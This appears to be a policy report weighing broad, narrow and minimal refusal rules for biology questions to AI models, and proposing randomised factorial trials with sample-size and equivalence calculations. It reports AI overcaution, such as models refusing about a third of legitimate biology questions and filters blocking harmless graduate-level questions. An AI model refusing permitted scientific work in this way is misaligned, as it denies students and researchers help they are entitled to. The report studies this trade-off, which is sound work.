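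The 85% cut is a relative figure. If biology had accounted for all of those switches, and the cut had applied evenly, the share of affected sessions would have fallen from under 5% to under 0.75%. But nobody outside Anthropic knows biology's share, and Buntz points out that the company has not published an absolute false alarm rate or the make-up of its test questions.

It is also unclear what fell by 85%. In August, Anthropic said the figure was for all biology-related switches across its products. In the September version that Buntz reports, it was for harmless elementary biology and medical questions. If the September description is right, the figure is no use to a virologist, because it leaves out the questions virologists ask at work.

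One comparison suggests that safeguards slightly reduce performance on research tasks. On a test of 70 scientific research tasks, Anthropic scored Fable 5.2 at 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, at 75.3%. The 0.7-point gap is about half a task. For the previous version, Buntz gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points on the same test, so the true gap could easily be zero or several points. The test also covers physics, mathematics, engineering and Earth science, where the biology filters rarely matter.

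Refusal rates for legitimate questions are much higher in biology alone. Two Claude models refused about a third of the legitimate biology questions in Mahato's study, and Anthropic's 2025 filters blocked about a fifth of the harmless questions in a graduate-level set. OpenAI gives no rate, but it acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards create "high friction for some researchers."

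### The case for broad refusal

People who favour broad refusal can point to the size of the possible harm. If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, raising its annual probability by a tenth of a percentage point adds 100 expected deaths a year. By comparison, a student whose question goes to a weaker model gets one slightly worse answer.

Unnecessary refusals are also easier for a company to correct than dangerous answers. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology block within two months of launch, but it couldn't have taken back dangerous help that the model had already given.

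Laboratory evidence also arrives late. When Anthropic had to set the rules for Fable 5 in June 2026, the largest public laboratory trial had tested models from the previous summer. The best explanation of that trial's result came out in November 2026, and by then newer models had stopped making several of the mistakes that had held the novices back. If a company waits for a laboratory trial of its current model before setting rules, that model will be old by the time the results arrive.

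OpenAI makes a similar argument. In 2025 it wrote that it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding on safeguards. It acknowledged that its assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions and couldn't definitively predict misuse. It also described physical access to laboratories and materials as a barrier, but not an absolute one. In 2024 it had called this barrier the more likely obstacle for an attacker.

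Harmful and legitimate requests can look the same. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A filter that allowed all requests about such work would also allow requests from people who want to use toxins to cause harm.

The captopril example is at least as good an argument against broad refusal as for it, since a broad filter would have blocked the scientists who developed the drug. The rest of the case for broad refusal is stronger, but it supports caution without setting a limit on what a company should refuse. The same reasoning would justify refusing to explain a blood test if someone could imagine the test helping an attacker. No trial has found that this kind of help matters, and Anthropic defended its block on such questions mainly on the grounds that it allowed an earlier release.

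The benefit of rerouting also depends on how much weaker the substitute is. On the virology test discussed in the last section, the gap between Mythos 5 and that summer's Opus model was about 9 points. The gap can be smaller for design work. When Anthropic tested how well its models could design proteins that attach to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. If the Opus model's own filters let a design request through, rerouting the request would withhold very little.

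### The case for narrow refusal

A narrow rule would refuse only help specific to producing weapons, and would answer general and educational questions. The argument for this rule is that very few people have a good reason to ask for a plan to acquire a biological weapon, so refusing everyone who asks would turn away almost no legitimate users. A great many people have good reasons to ask how to keep cells alive, so a filter on that subject would mostly stop students and researchers. It would stop an attacker only if the attacker had no textbook, teacher or other chatbot.

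It also has the best direct evidence. In Anthropic's three-group trial, the safeguards removed much of the model's help with planning. The trial ran in 2025, when Anthropic's filters targeted weapons and allowed most biology questions, so refusals much narrower than Fable 5's can apparently work.

However, a "narrow" refusal rule can cover more than the word suggests. Anthropic's 2025 filters blocked nearly three-quarters of the Virology Capabilities Test, and many virologists would call that broad. Anyone who defends a narrow rule has to say whether it covers advanced virology troubleshooting.

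The rule is weakest against trained people. In Anthropic's misuse cases, two scientists got help with toxin research because the company had designed its filter with novices in mind. Anthropic hoped to close this gap with Fable 5's broader block. Its concern is reasonable, but no controlled trial has measured how much trained biologists gain from language models in the laboratory.

OpenAI's rule is a compromise under which the model answers questions on nearly every subject but limits the detail. This hinders working scientists, who need the steps, more than students, who usually want an explanation.

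### The case for few refusals or none

No large company takes this position, but the trials could support a serious case for it. The Active Site trial suggests that refusals by mid-2025 models could have prevented only about 2 successes per 100 novices, and a refused person can often use another company's model or an open-weight one.

On this view, effort is better spent on checking materials. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon eventually has to buy materials, and a supplier can check the order no matter which model the buyer used. OpenAI is supporting Fourth Eon Biosecurity, a company that screens orders for custom-made DNA, including novel designs, by what the DNA would do. OpenAI also writes that biology is physical, and that defence needs better screening and safer supply chains, among other things.

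The threat-chain arithmetic partly supports this. In the invented example earlier in the report, a model doubled the chance of success at production. Checks that halved the chance of acquiring materials, from 40% to 20%, would exactly cancel that doubling, and they would also hinder people who never use AI.

But the chances of success at each step multiply, so good checks on materials are no reason to give up refusals. If checks halve the number of attacks and refusals cut the remainder by a fifth, 40% of the attacks remain. No one in this debate has measured whether checks on materials "do more" than refusals, though the claim is plausible because the checks reach more people. OpenAI recommends such checks alongside its own refusals.

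The laboratory finding is also too narrow to justify abolishing refusals, because it covers only beginners using mid-2025 models on harmless tasks. Planning trials with models of about the same age found large gains, as did the written troubleshooting tests. Anyone who wants to abolish refusals has to argue that these gains would not improve laboratory work, including for people who already have laboratory skills.

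### The evidence by type of question

The three positions look different when biology questions are sorted by type. The table compares people who had language models with people who had only the internet.

| Type of question | Have people with models done better? | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook facts | No trial tests these separately | Whether a chatbot helps more than a search engine with simple facts |
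| Planning | Yes in most trials since 2025, though not in the 2024 trials or by Amazon's standard | Whether people with better plans get further in a laboratory |
| Practical troubleshooting | Yes on written questions, and possibly a little at the bench | The gain from 2026 models, and for trained biologists |
| Design work | No controlled comparison of design on its own | Nearly everything about uplift |

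**Textbook facts.** Nothing in the trials supports refusing these questions. OpenAI found in 2024 that a web search already turned up a surprising amount of dangerous material, so a simple fact from a chatbot is unlikely to make much difference. But Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of the models' help to novices came from finding and sorting published information. If so, a long conversation of ordinary facts might help a beginner more than any single answer. A filter that checks one question at a time would miss that, and blocking all ordinary facts would be absurd, so reviewing whole conversations seems better.

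**Planning.** The evidence for refusal is strongest for planning. Anthropic and AISI both found large gains, and Amazon's finding of no material gain in biology does not rule out a moderate gain. Planning is also the only type for which a trial with people has compared a safeguarded model with an unrestricted one. Hardly anyone legitimately needs a complete plan for a weapon, so refusing does little harm.

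The case for refusing to help with a laboratory plan gets weaker as the plan gets more ordinary. PhD biologists wrote much better protocols with Claude, but writing protocols is a routine part of their work. Refusing to help anyone write them would deprive many people of a benefit, and the effect of that help on finished laboratory work is unknown.

**Practical troubleshooting.** Models helped novices a great deal with written virology questions. In the Active Site trial, novices could ask models about whatever had gone wrong, but the clearest gain was in cell culture, a skill too ordinary to restrict for the public. The trials therefore give some support to withholding detailed troubleshooting for the most dangerous virology, with exceptions for verified scientists, as both companies now do in different ways. They give hardly any support to withholding it for everyday laboratory work.

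**Design work** means using a computer to create or change molecules or organisms, and the evidence that models can do it is strong. Anthropic reports that its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, and that the model matched or beat skilled people when it worked alone with the right software. Nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong drug candidates. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes further results from a combination of Mythos and Opus models, and it was published while Fable was still blocking such work for the public.

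These results show what the model and its expert users can do, but no control group did the same tasks with ordinary software, which protein designers already have in abundance. The tasks also involved useful proteins rather than dangerous ones. The closest thing to a controlled test is the 13-hour virology task in the study by Zhang and colleagues, which found no gain but was too small to rule one out.

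The companies' rules are strict about design because the models are now very good at it, though there is almost no evidence for or against uplift there. That skill is a reasonable ground for caution, especially as design is the type most relevant to novel weapons, but it doesn't show that refusals work.

### Who has to prove what

People who say that uplift has not been shown and people who say that it can't be ruled out often quote the same trial, and both are usually right. The table shows why, using the Active Site results for the core tasks. The first interval comes from Hong and colleagues, and the other three come from applying a standard approximation to their counts.

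| Task | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Uplift shown? | Doubling ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | No | No |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.60 | No | Yes |
| Cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.71 | No | Yes |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.71 to 3.33 | No | No |

All four intervals include 1, so the data are compatible with models making no difference. Two of them, including the one for the full sequence, also include 2, a doubling of the success rate. A doubling was impossible for cell culture because more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. People can therefore cite the trial accurately to argue for fewer refusals, using the fourth column, or for more, using two rows of the fifth.

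The disagreement is therefore about which default to apply when the evidence is inconclusive. Amazon and Anthropic chose opposite defaults for their own trials, and OpenAI's rejection of "wait and see" puts it on Anthropic's side. All three can describe their rule as following the evidence, even though the default determines the outcome in uncertain cases.

Requiring proof of uplift before a model refuses gives companies a reason to run weak studies. The Active Site trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A company that ran a smaller trial would be even less likely to detect uplift, and could truthfully report that it had found none.

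A rule that keeps refusals in place until studies rule out uplift is just as easy to abuse, because no study can rule it out completely and a company could therefore keep almost any refusal forever. Suppose models add nothing to the novices' 6.6% success rate. To have an 80% chance of showing that the gain is below one percentage point, a study would need about 7,600 people in each group, roughly a hundred times as many as Active Site had. Showing that the gain is below a tenth of a point would take about 760,000 people in each group.

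Both rules become more reasonable if the company says beforehand how big a gain would matter. A larger trial could rule out a doubling, for example, but it couldn't rule out any uplift at all. Anthropic published such limits for its Opus 4 trial, but the trial was too small to show whether the model was within them.

The right default also depends on how much harm a mistaken refusal or a mistaken answer would do, which an uplift trial doesn't measure. Mistakenly refusing to give a complete weapon plan does almost no harm, so it makes sense to refuse until somebody shows that the help is harmless. For textbook facts, a mistaken refusal does more harm than a mistaken answer, so people who want to block them should have to show uplift first. Troubleshooting and design are harder because both mistakes can do serious harm. Verified access is valuable there mainly because it reduces the harm of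 a mistaken refusal. A virologist who can apply for a less restricted model loses some time and privacy but still gets help, though a student or an independent researcher without an institution may not qualify.

Whoever applies the default also needs checking, because a company relies on its own judgement both when it restricts a model whose risk it can't rule out and when it decides that stricter protection isn't needed yet. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to how Anthropic handled the second kind of decision for chemical and biological (CB) risks from Claude Mythos 5.1. It argues that Anthropic's finding relied largely on subjective evidence. It points out that Anthropic gave outside reviewers a near-final version of the model to examine other risks, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical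 and biological ones. It also asks Anthropic to give the model more computing time in its tests, or to explain why the current amount is enough, since a model with too little time may look weaker than it is.

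## What study could decide which questions to refuse?

Companies changed their refusal rules several times in 2026, but nobody seems to have published a trial that compares one rule with another. Anthropic's three-group trial was a good start, but it compared a safeguarded model with an unrestricted one. No large company proposes to drop refusals altogether, so it would be more useful to compare rules that refuse a little with rules that refuse a lot. The same study should measure how much each rule hinders scientists' work.

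### Four groups and one model

The trial would randomly assign novices to four groups. One group would have only the internet, and the other three would also have the same model with different refusal rules. The model would answer everything for the unrestricted group. It would refuse requests specific to making a weapon for the narrow-refusal group, and would also refuse most advanced virology, toxicology and design questions for the broad-refusal group. Everyone would attempt the same harmless proxy tasks, and the graders would not know which group each participant was in.

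To apply refusal rules to harmless tasks, researchers would have to adjust the filter, because a normal one would let most of the questions through. In RAND's test of biology software, the closed models usually complied when the protein was harmless. Before the trial, specialists would write down which dangerous task each proxy stands for and set the filter to treat questions about the proxy as if they were about that task. A small cleared team could check the match by putting the proxy and dangerous versions of each question to the real filter and counting refusals, so no volunteer would see the dangerous ones.

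A parallel group of working scientists would do their ordinary research under the same rules, with the filter in its normal state. This part of the study doesn't need an internet-only group, since nobody proposes taking models away from scientists.

| Group (invented numbers) | Novices who succeed | Tasks a scientist finishes in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 5% | not tested |
| Unrestricted model | 25% | 20 |
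| Narrow refusals | 13% | 19 |
| Broad refusals | 11% | 15 |

With these numbers, the unrestricted model has an absolute uplift of 20 points. The refusal effect is 12 points for the narrow rule and 14 for the broad one. Switching from the narrow rule to the broad one would prevent 2 more successes per 100 novices, but each scientist would lose 4 tasks a month. Neither column alone would justify a choice between the rules.

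The researchers also have to decide what participants may do after a refusal. In most trials, a participant who secretly uses another company's chatbot spoils the comparison. Here the researchers want to study that behavior, because real users do the same. They could give a randomly chosen half of each group an additional, open-weight model. Comparing the groups separately among people with and without that model would show how much refusals withhold in each case.

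### Measuring the cost to scientists

Each scientist could work for a month under each rule, in random order, so that researchers can compare the same person's work under different rules. This needs fewer participants than assigning each scientist to one rule, but a scientist who learns a technique from the unrestricted model in the first month will still know it in the second. Researchers would count false refusals, finished tasks and time spent rewording questions. The tasks should include data analysis, design and writing as well as bench work. Hall describes researchers who use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory, so a study that counted only finished experiments would probably understate how much refusals hinder research.

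One researcher interviewed for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, a working paper by Paskov and colleagues that RAND published in March 2026, suggested a cheaper approach. Companies often release products in phases anyway, and the order of release can serve as an experiment. A company that is about to narrow its biology filter could give the new version to a randomly chosen half of its biology users first and compare the two halves for a few weeks. This wouldn't measure the effect on misuse, but it would provide real figures for some of the false alarm rates that are now unpublished.

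### Which questions does the help come from?

Narrow and broad refusal rules differ in many ways at once, so if the broad rule worked better, researchers wouldn't know whether the improvement came from refusing design questions, troubleshooting questions or something else. They can find out by randomising each category separately. For each participant, a computer would randomly decide whether the model answers or refuses textbook questions, then do the same for planning, troubleshooting and design questions. This gives 16 possible combinations.

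Medical researchers call this a factorial trial. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* describes how they estimate each treatment's effect by averaging over the settings of the others. About half the participants would get answers to troubleshooting questions, and researchers could compare them with everyone else. They could then regroup the same people by whether they got answers to planning questions. Around 860 people could be enough to compare two groups of 430 for each of the four categories, whereas four separate trials would need about 3,440 people.

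The study has to randomize people rather than single questions. Someone who is refused will usually ask something else next, so one refusal affects the rest of the conversation.

Averages can mislead when the categories depend on one another. Here is a simplified example with two categories.

| Success rate (invented numbers) | Troubleshooting refused | Troubleshooting answered |
|---|---|---|
| Planning refused | 5% | 7% |
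| Planning answered | 6% | 20% |

Answering planning questions adds 1 point when the model refuses troubleshooting questions and 13 when it answers them, an average of 7. A company that now answers both would remove 13 points by refusing planning alone, and only 2 more by refusing troubleshooting as well. If scientists rarely ask for the kind of plan the rule covers but constantly ask for troubleshooting, refusing planning alone is the better rule. But either kind of help might instead be enough by itself, in which case refusing only one would achieve almost nothing.

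Detecting a dependence between two categories takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. Help in one category can also make the effect of another harder to detect. If planning help raised the success rate among people without troubleshooting help from 5% to 15%, detecting a further 5-point gain from troubleshooting help would take about 900 people in each half of the study instead of 430.

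### How many people?

For two groups of equal size and a pass-or-fail outcome, the usual formula is:

- People per group = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, p̄ is their average, and 1.96 and 0.84 again correspond to a two-sided 5% test and 80% power. Bhandari, Petrisor and Schemitsch (2007), in *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, work through an ankle surgery example with rates of 5% and 10% and get 433 patients per group. The same formula gives the other rows below.

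| Success rates compared | What the comparison might be | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | A large uplift from the unrestricted model | about 50 |
| 25% and 15% | Refusals that remove half of that uplift | about 250 |
| 5% and 10% | A small uplift | about 430 |
| 25% and 20% | Refusals that remove a quarter of the large uplift | about 1,090 |

A trial that can easily show that a model helps may therefore be far too small to show how much refusals reduce that help. The four-group trial would need 200 novices at 50 per group, or about 1,720 at 430 per group. Detecting the difference between the narrow rule (13%) and the broad rule (11%) in the invented table would take about 4,100 people in each of those two groups.

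These numbers are only as accurate as the guessed success rates. Hong and colleagues calculated that about 75 people per group would give them 90% power, but they had assumed that the internet-only group would succeed nearly three times as often as it did. They suggest larger pilot studies, or longer trials that give novices time to finish. Bhandari and colleagues warn that researchers are tempted to assume a large effect because it lets them recruit fewer people. A company that wanted to report no uplift would also be tempted to assume a large effect, because a smaller study is more likely to miss real uplift.

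Scoring progress instead of success or failure would make a real difference between groups easier to detect. In a review of 196 orthopaedic trials, Bhandari and colleagues found that studies with a continuous measure, such as healing time, reached 80% power about twice as often as studies with a yes-or-no outcome. If researchers scored how far each novice got, they would need about 63 people per group to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. But novices can make progress without succeeding, as the cloning task in the Active Site trial showed.

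*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims, because false findings set bad precedents in a young field. That would raise the required sample sizes from 430 to about 740 and from 50 to about 83. The stricter threshold makes sense for a claim that a model has made science faster, but less sense for deciding which questions to refuse, because missing a real uplift could be worse than a false alarm.

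### How small is negligible?

People who want to relax a refusal rule have to show that relaxing it does little harm, which requires an equivalence test like the one Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. The equivalence margin is the largest effect that researchers are willing to call negligible. The whole confidence interval for the difference between two groups has to lie within this margin (Axelsson, 2025, *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*).

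Suppose the margin is 5 points, and novices under the narrow rule succeed 1 point more often than novices under the broad rule. The narrow rule passes if the interval runs from −2 to +4 points, but the trial is inconclusive if it runs from −6 to +8.

Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the data. Otherwise, they could see the interval from −6 to +8 and then claim a margin of 10 points, and almost any small trial would pass.

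Choosing the margin is the hard part. *Conditional equivalence testing* points out that a margin that is too wide makes the claim meaningless, and one that is too narrow makes equivalence very difficult to show. If 5% of novices succeed in both groups, the formula in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives about 400 people per group for a margin of 5 percentage points and about 2,500 for a margin of 2.

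Five more percentage points of novice success might matter. They would add about 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk of a large outbreak, by the rough rule fitted earlier to the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected. One company's refusal policy would cause the full increase only if attackers had no other model to use, but the forecasts are a better starting point than a round number.

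Axelsson also describes a medical guideline that limits the margin to half the smallest plausible effect of the established treatment. If an earlier trial had shown that broad refusals remove 14 points, with an interval from 8 to 20, the margin for a looser rule would be at most 4 points, half of the interval's lower end.

Two of Axelsson's warnings apply strongly to refusals. The first is that poor execution pushes results towards "no difference". If participants barely use the model, as some in the Active Site trial did, every rule will look equally good, and a company that hopes to relax its rule has little reason to fix this. Researchers should set a minimum level of use and report results for everyone as well as for those who reached it. The second is that small losses can add up. If a company loosens its rule three times and each new rule is within 5 points of the last, the final rule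 could be nearly 15 points worse than the original. Researchers should compare every new rule with the original, or with the unrestricted model and the internet.

### Money, time and volunteers

According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench questions and $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. The trial's cost comes to about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, the four-group trial would cost about $2.5 million with 50 people per group and $21 million with 430. The larger figure is probably too high, because METR says most of the costs are fixed. METR sees skilled staff as the bigger obstacle, since the Active Site trial took four people more than a year. It suggests that AI companies could pool money for such trials or that government institutes could run them.

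A harder problem is that trials are slow compared with model releases. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and a company usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The results of even a well-run trial may therefore apply to a model that few people still use.

Changes to the model during a trial are a nuisance in an ordinary uplift study, but they would be especially damaging here because the refusals are the treatment. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse much more often partway through the researcher's preparations, though its name had not changed. The company would have to supply a frozen copy of the model and its filters for the whole trial. Alternatively, every group could receive updates at the same time, which would keep the comparison fair, but the model being tested would still change during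 the trial.

Researchers can't hide the treatment completely, because participants would notice refusals, but they can avoid telling the three model groups which refusal rule applies to them. This would reduce the effect of participants' expectations, because everyone in those groups would be using a chatbot.

Trained biologists matter most for the broad rule, but they are hard to recruit. METR expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder than trials with novices, partly because success at new research is hard to define. One researcher in the RAND interviews studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Biology students could likewise stand in for biologists, but they would lack the bench experience that makes trained people worrying.

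No trial can test the dangerous task itself, so its conclusions depend on how closely the proxy tasks match it. Even a harmless trial can produce sensitive results, because a table showing which categories of question novices get the most help with would also interest an attacker. Paskov and colleagues suggest advisory boards and tiered reports, with full details only for approved readers. The Active Site trial had a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts, who authorised publication.

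### Regular trials to check the benchmarks

METR doesn't think companies can run a large trial for every new model. It proposes in-depth trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper benchmarks are still a good guide. Companies would keep running the benchmarks on each model in between.

Researchers would run the benchmark on every model in the trial and check whether novices do better with higher-scoring models. If they do, a jump in scores between trials would be a reason to tighten refusals at once. One possible benchmark is BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI published in November 2026 and describes in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. It tests how well AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks.

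Two trials a year with one model each would give only four data points after two years, too few to trust a trend. Each trial should include several models, which METR says is straightforward once the volunteers are in place. Computer-based trials could supplement these. Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift with far fewer people than Active Site had, so researchers could test refusal categories on a computer first and run laboratory trials only for the important ones.

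METR's plan depends on companies being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a closed model helps novices more than expected, its developer can tighten the filters the same week. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that after release, so the trial has to come before it. METR also warns companies not to wait for a bad result before building safeguards, because recent filters probably took months to develop.

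### Registering the decision

Researchers often register their main outcome and analysis before a trial. For a refusal trial, the company should also register what it will do in response to each possible result. Amazon's preset rule for material uplift and the advance forecasts for the Active Site trial are partial examples, but neither commits a company to changing what it refuses.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should describe how people use the model instead of testing a yes-or-no question, because regulators and designers don't currently face a single go/no-go decision. That is fair for a small pilot, but companies already make yes-or-no decisions about whether to answer a category of question.

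A registration could look like this, with one decision for each category of question.

| Result for a category | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| Refusing it cuts novice success by more than the margin, at little cost to scientists | Refuse it for everyone |
| Refusing it cuts novice success by more than the margin, at high cost to scientists | Refuse it for the public and answer verified scientists |
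| The whole interval lies within the margin | Answer it |
| The interval extends past the margin but doesn't rule out a smaller effect | Apply the default chosen beforehand and run a larger trial by a set date |

The last row will probably be the most common result, so the default and the date matter. Without a date, a company could keep an untested refusal, or leave a category open, indefinitely. The registration should also specify when a result expires, for example when a new model scores 10 points higher on the benchmark that the trial checked.

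An independent body should hold the registration, because companies have changed their own thresholds before. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that an outside party confirm the registration was complete before data collection began, and that researchers disclose any support from the companies whose models they test. Company funding doesn't necessarily compromise a trial. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the Active Site trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

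### What no trial can supply

Volunteers in uplift studies don't want to hurt anyone. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. An attacker might work much harder than these participants, or give up after the first refusal, and researchers can't recruit attackers to find out.

A trial also can't measure how many people will attempt an attack. Suppose researchers find that refusing one category of questions prevents 3 successes per 100 novices, and that a novice who succeeds has a 1% chance of completing the rest of the threat chain. If ten people a year attempt an attack, the refusals prevent one attack about every 330 years. If one person a decade does, they prevent one about every 33,000 years. For an attack that kills 100,000 people, the refusals prevent an expected 300 deaths a year in the first case and 3 in the second, but the trial's results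 would be identical.

People also disagree about how much weight to give a rare catastrophe. Counting expected deaths treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths as equal to 100 certain deaths. People who think an epidemic does damage beyond the deaths would give it more weight, and people who distrust such small probabilities would give it less. The harm from false refusals is also hard to weigh, because a month of lost work might have gone into a treatment that saves lives, and counting finished tasks in a trial doesn't show which lost months would have.
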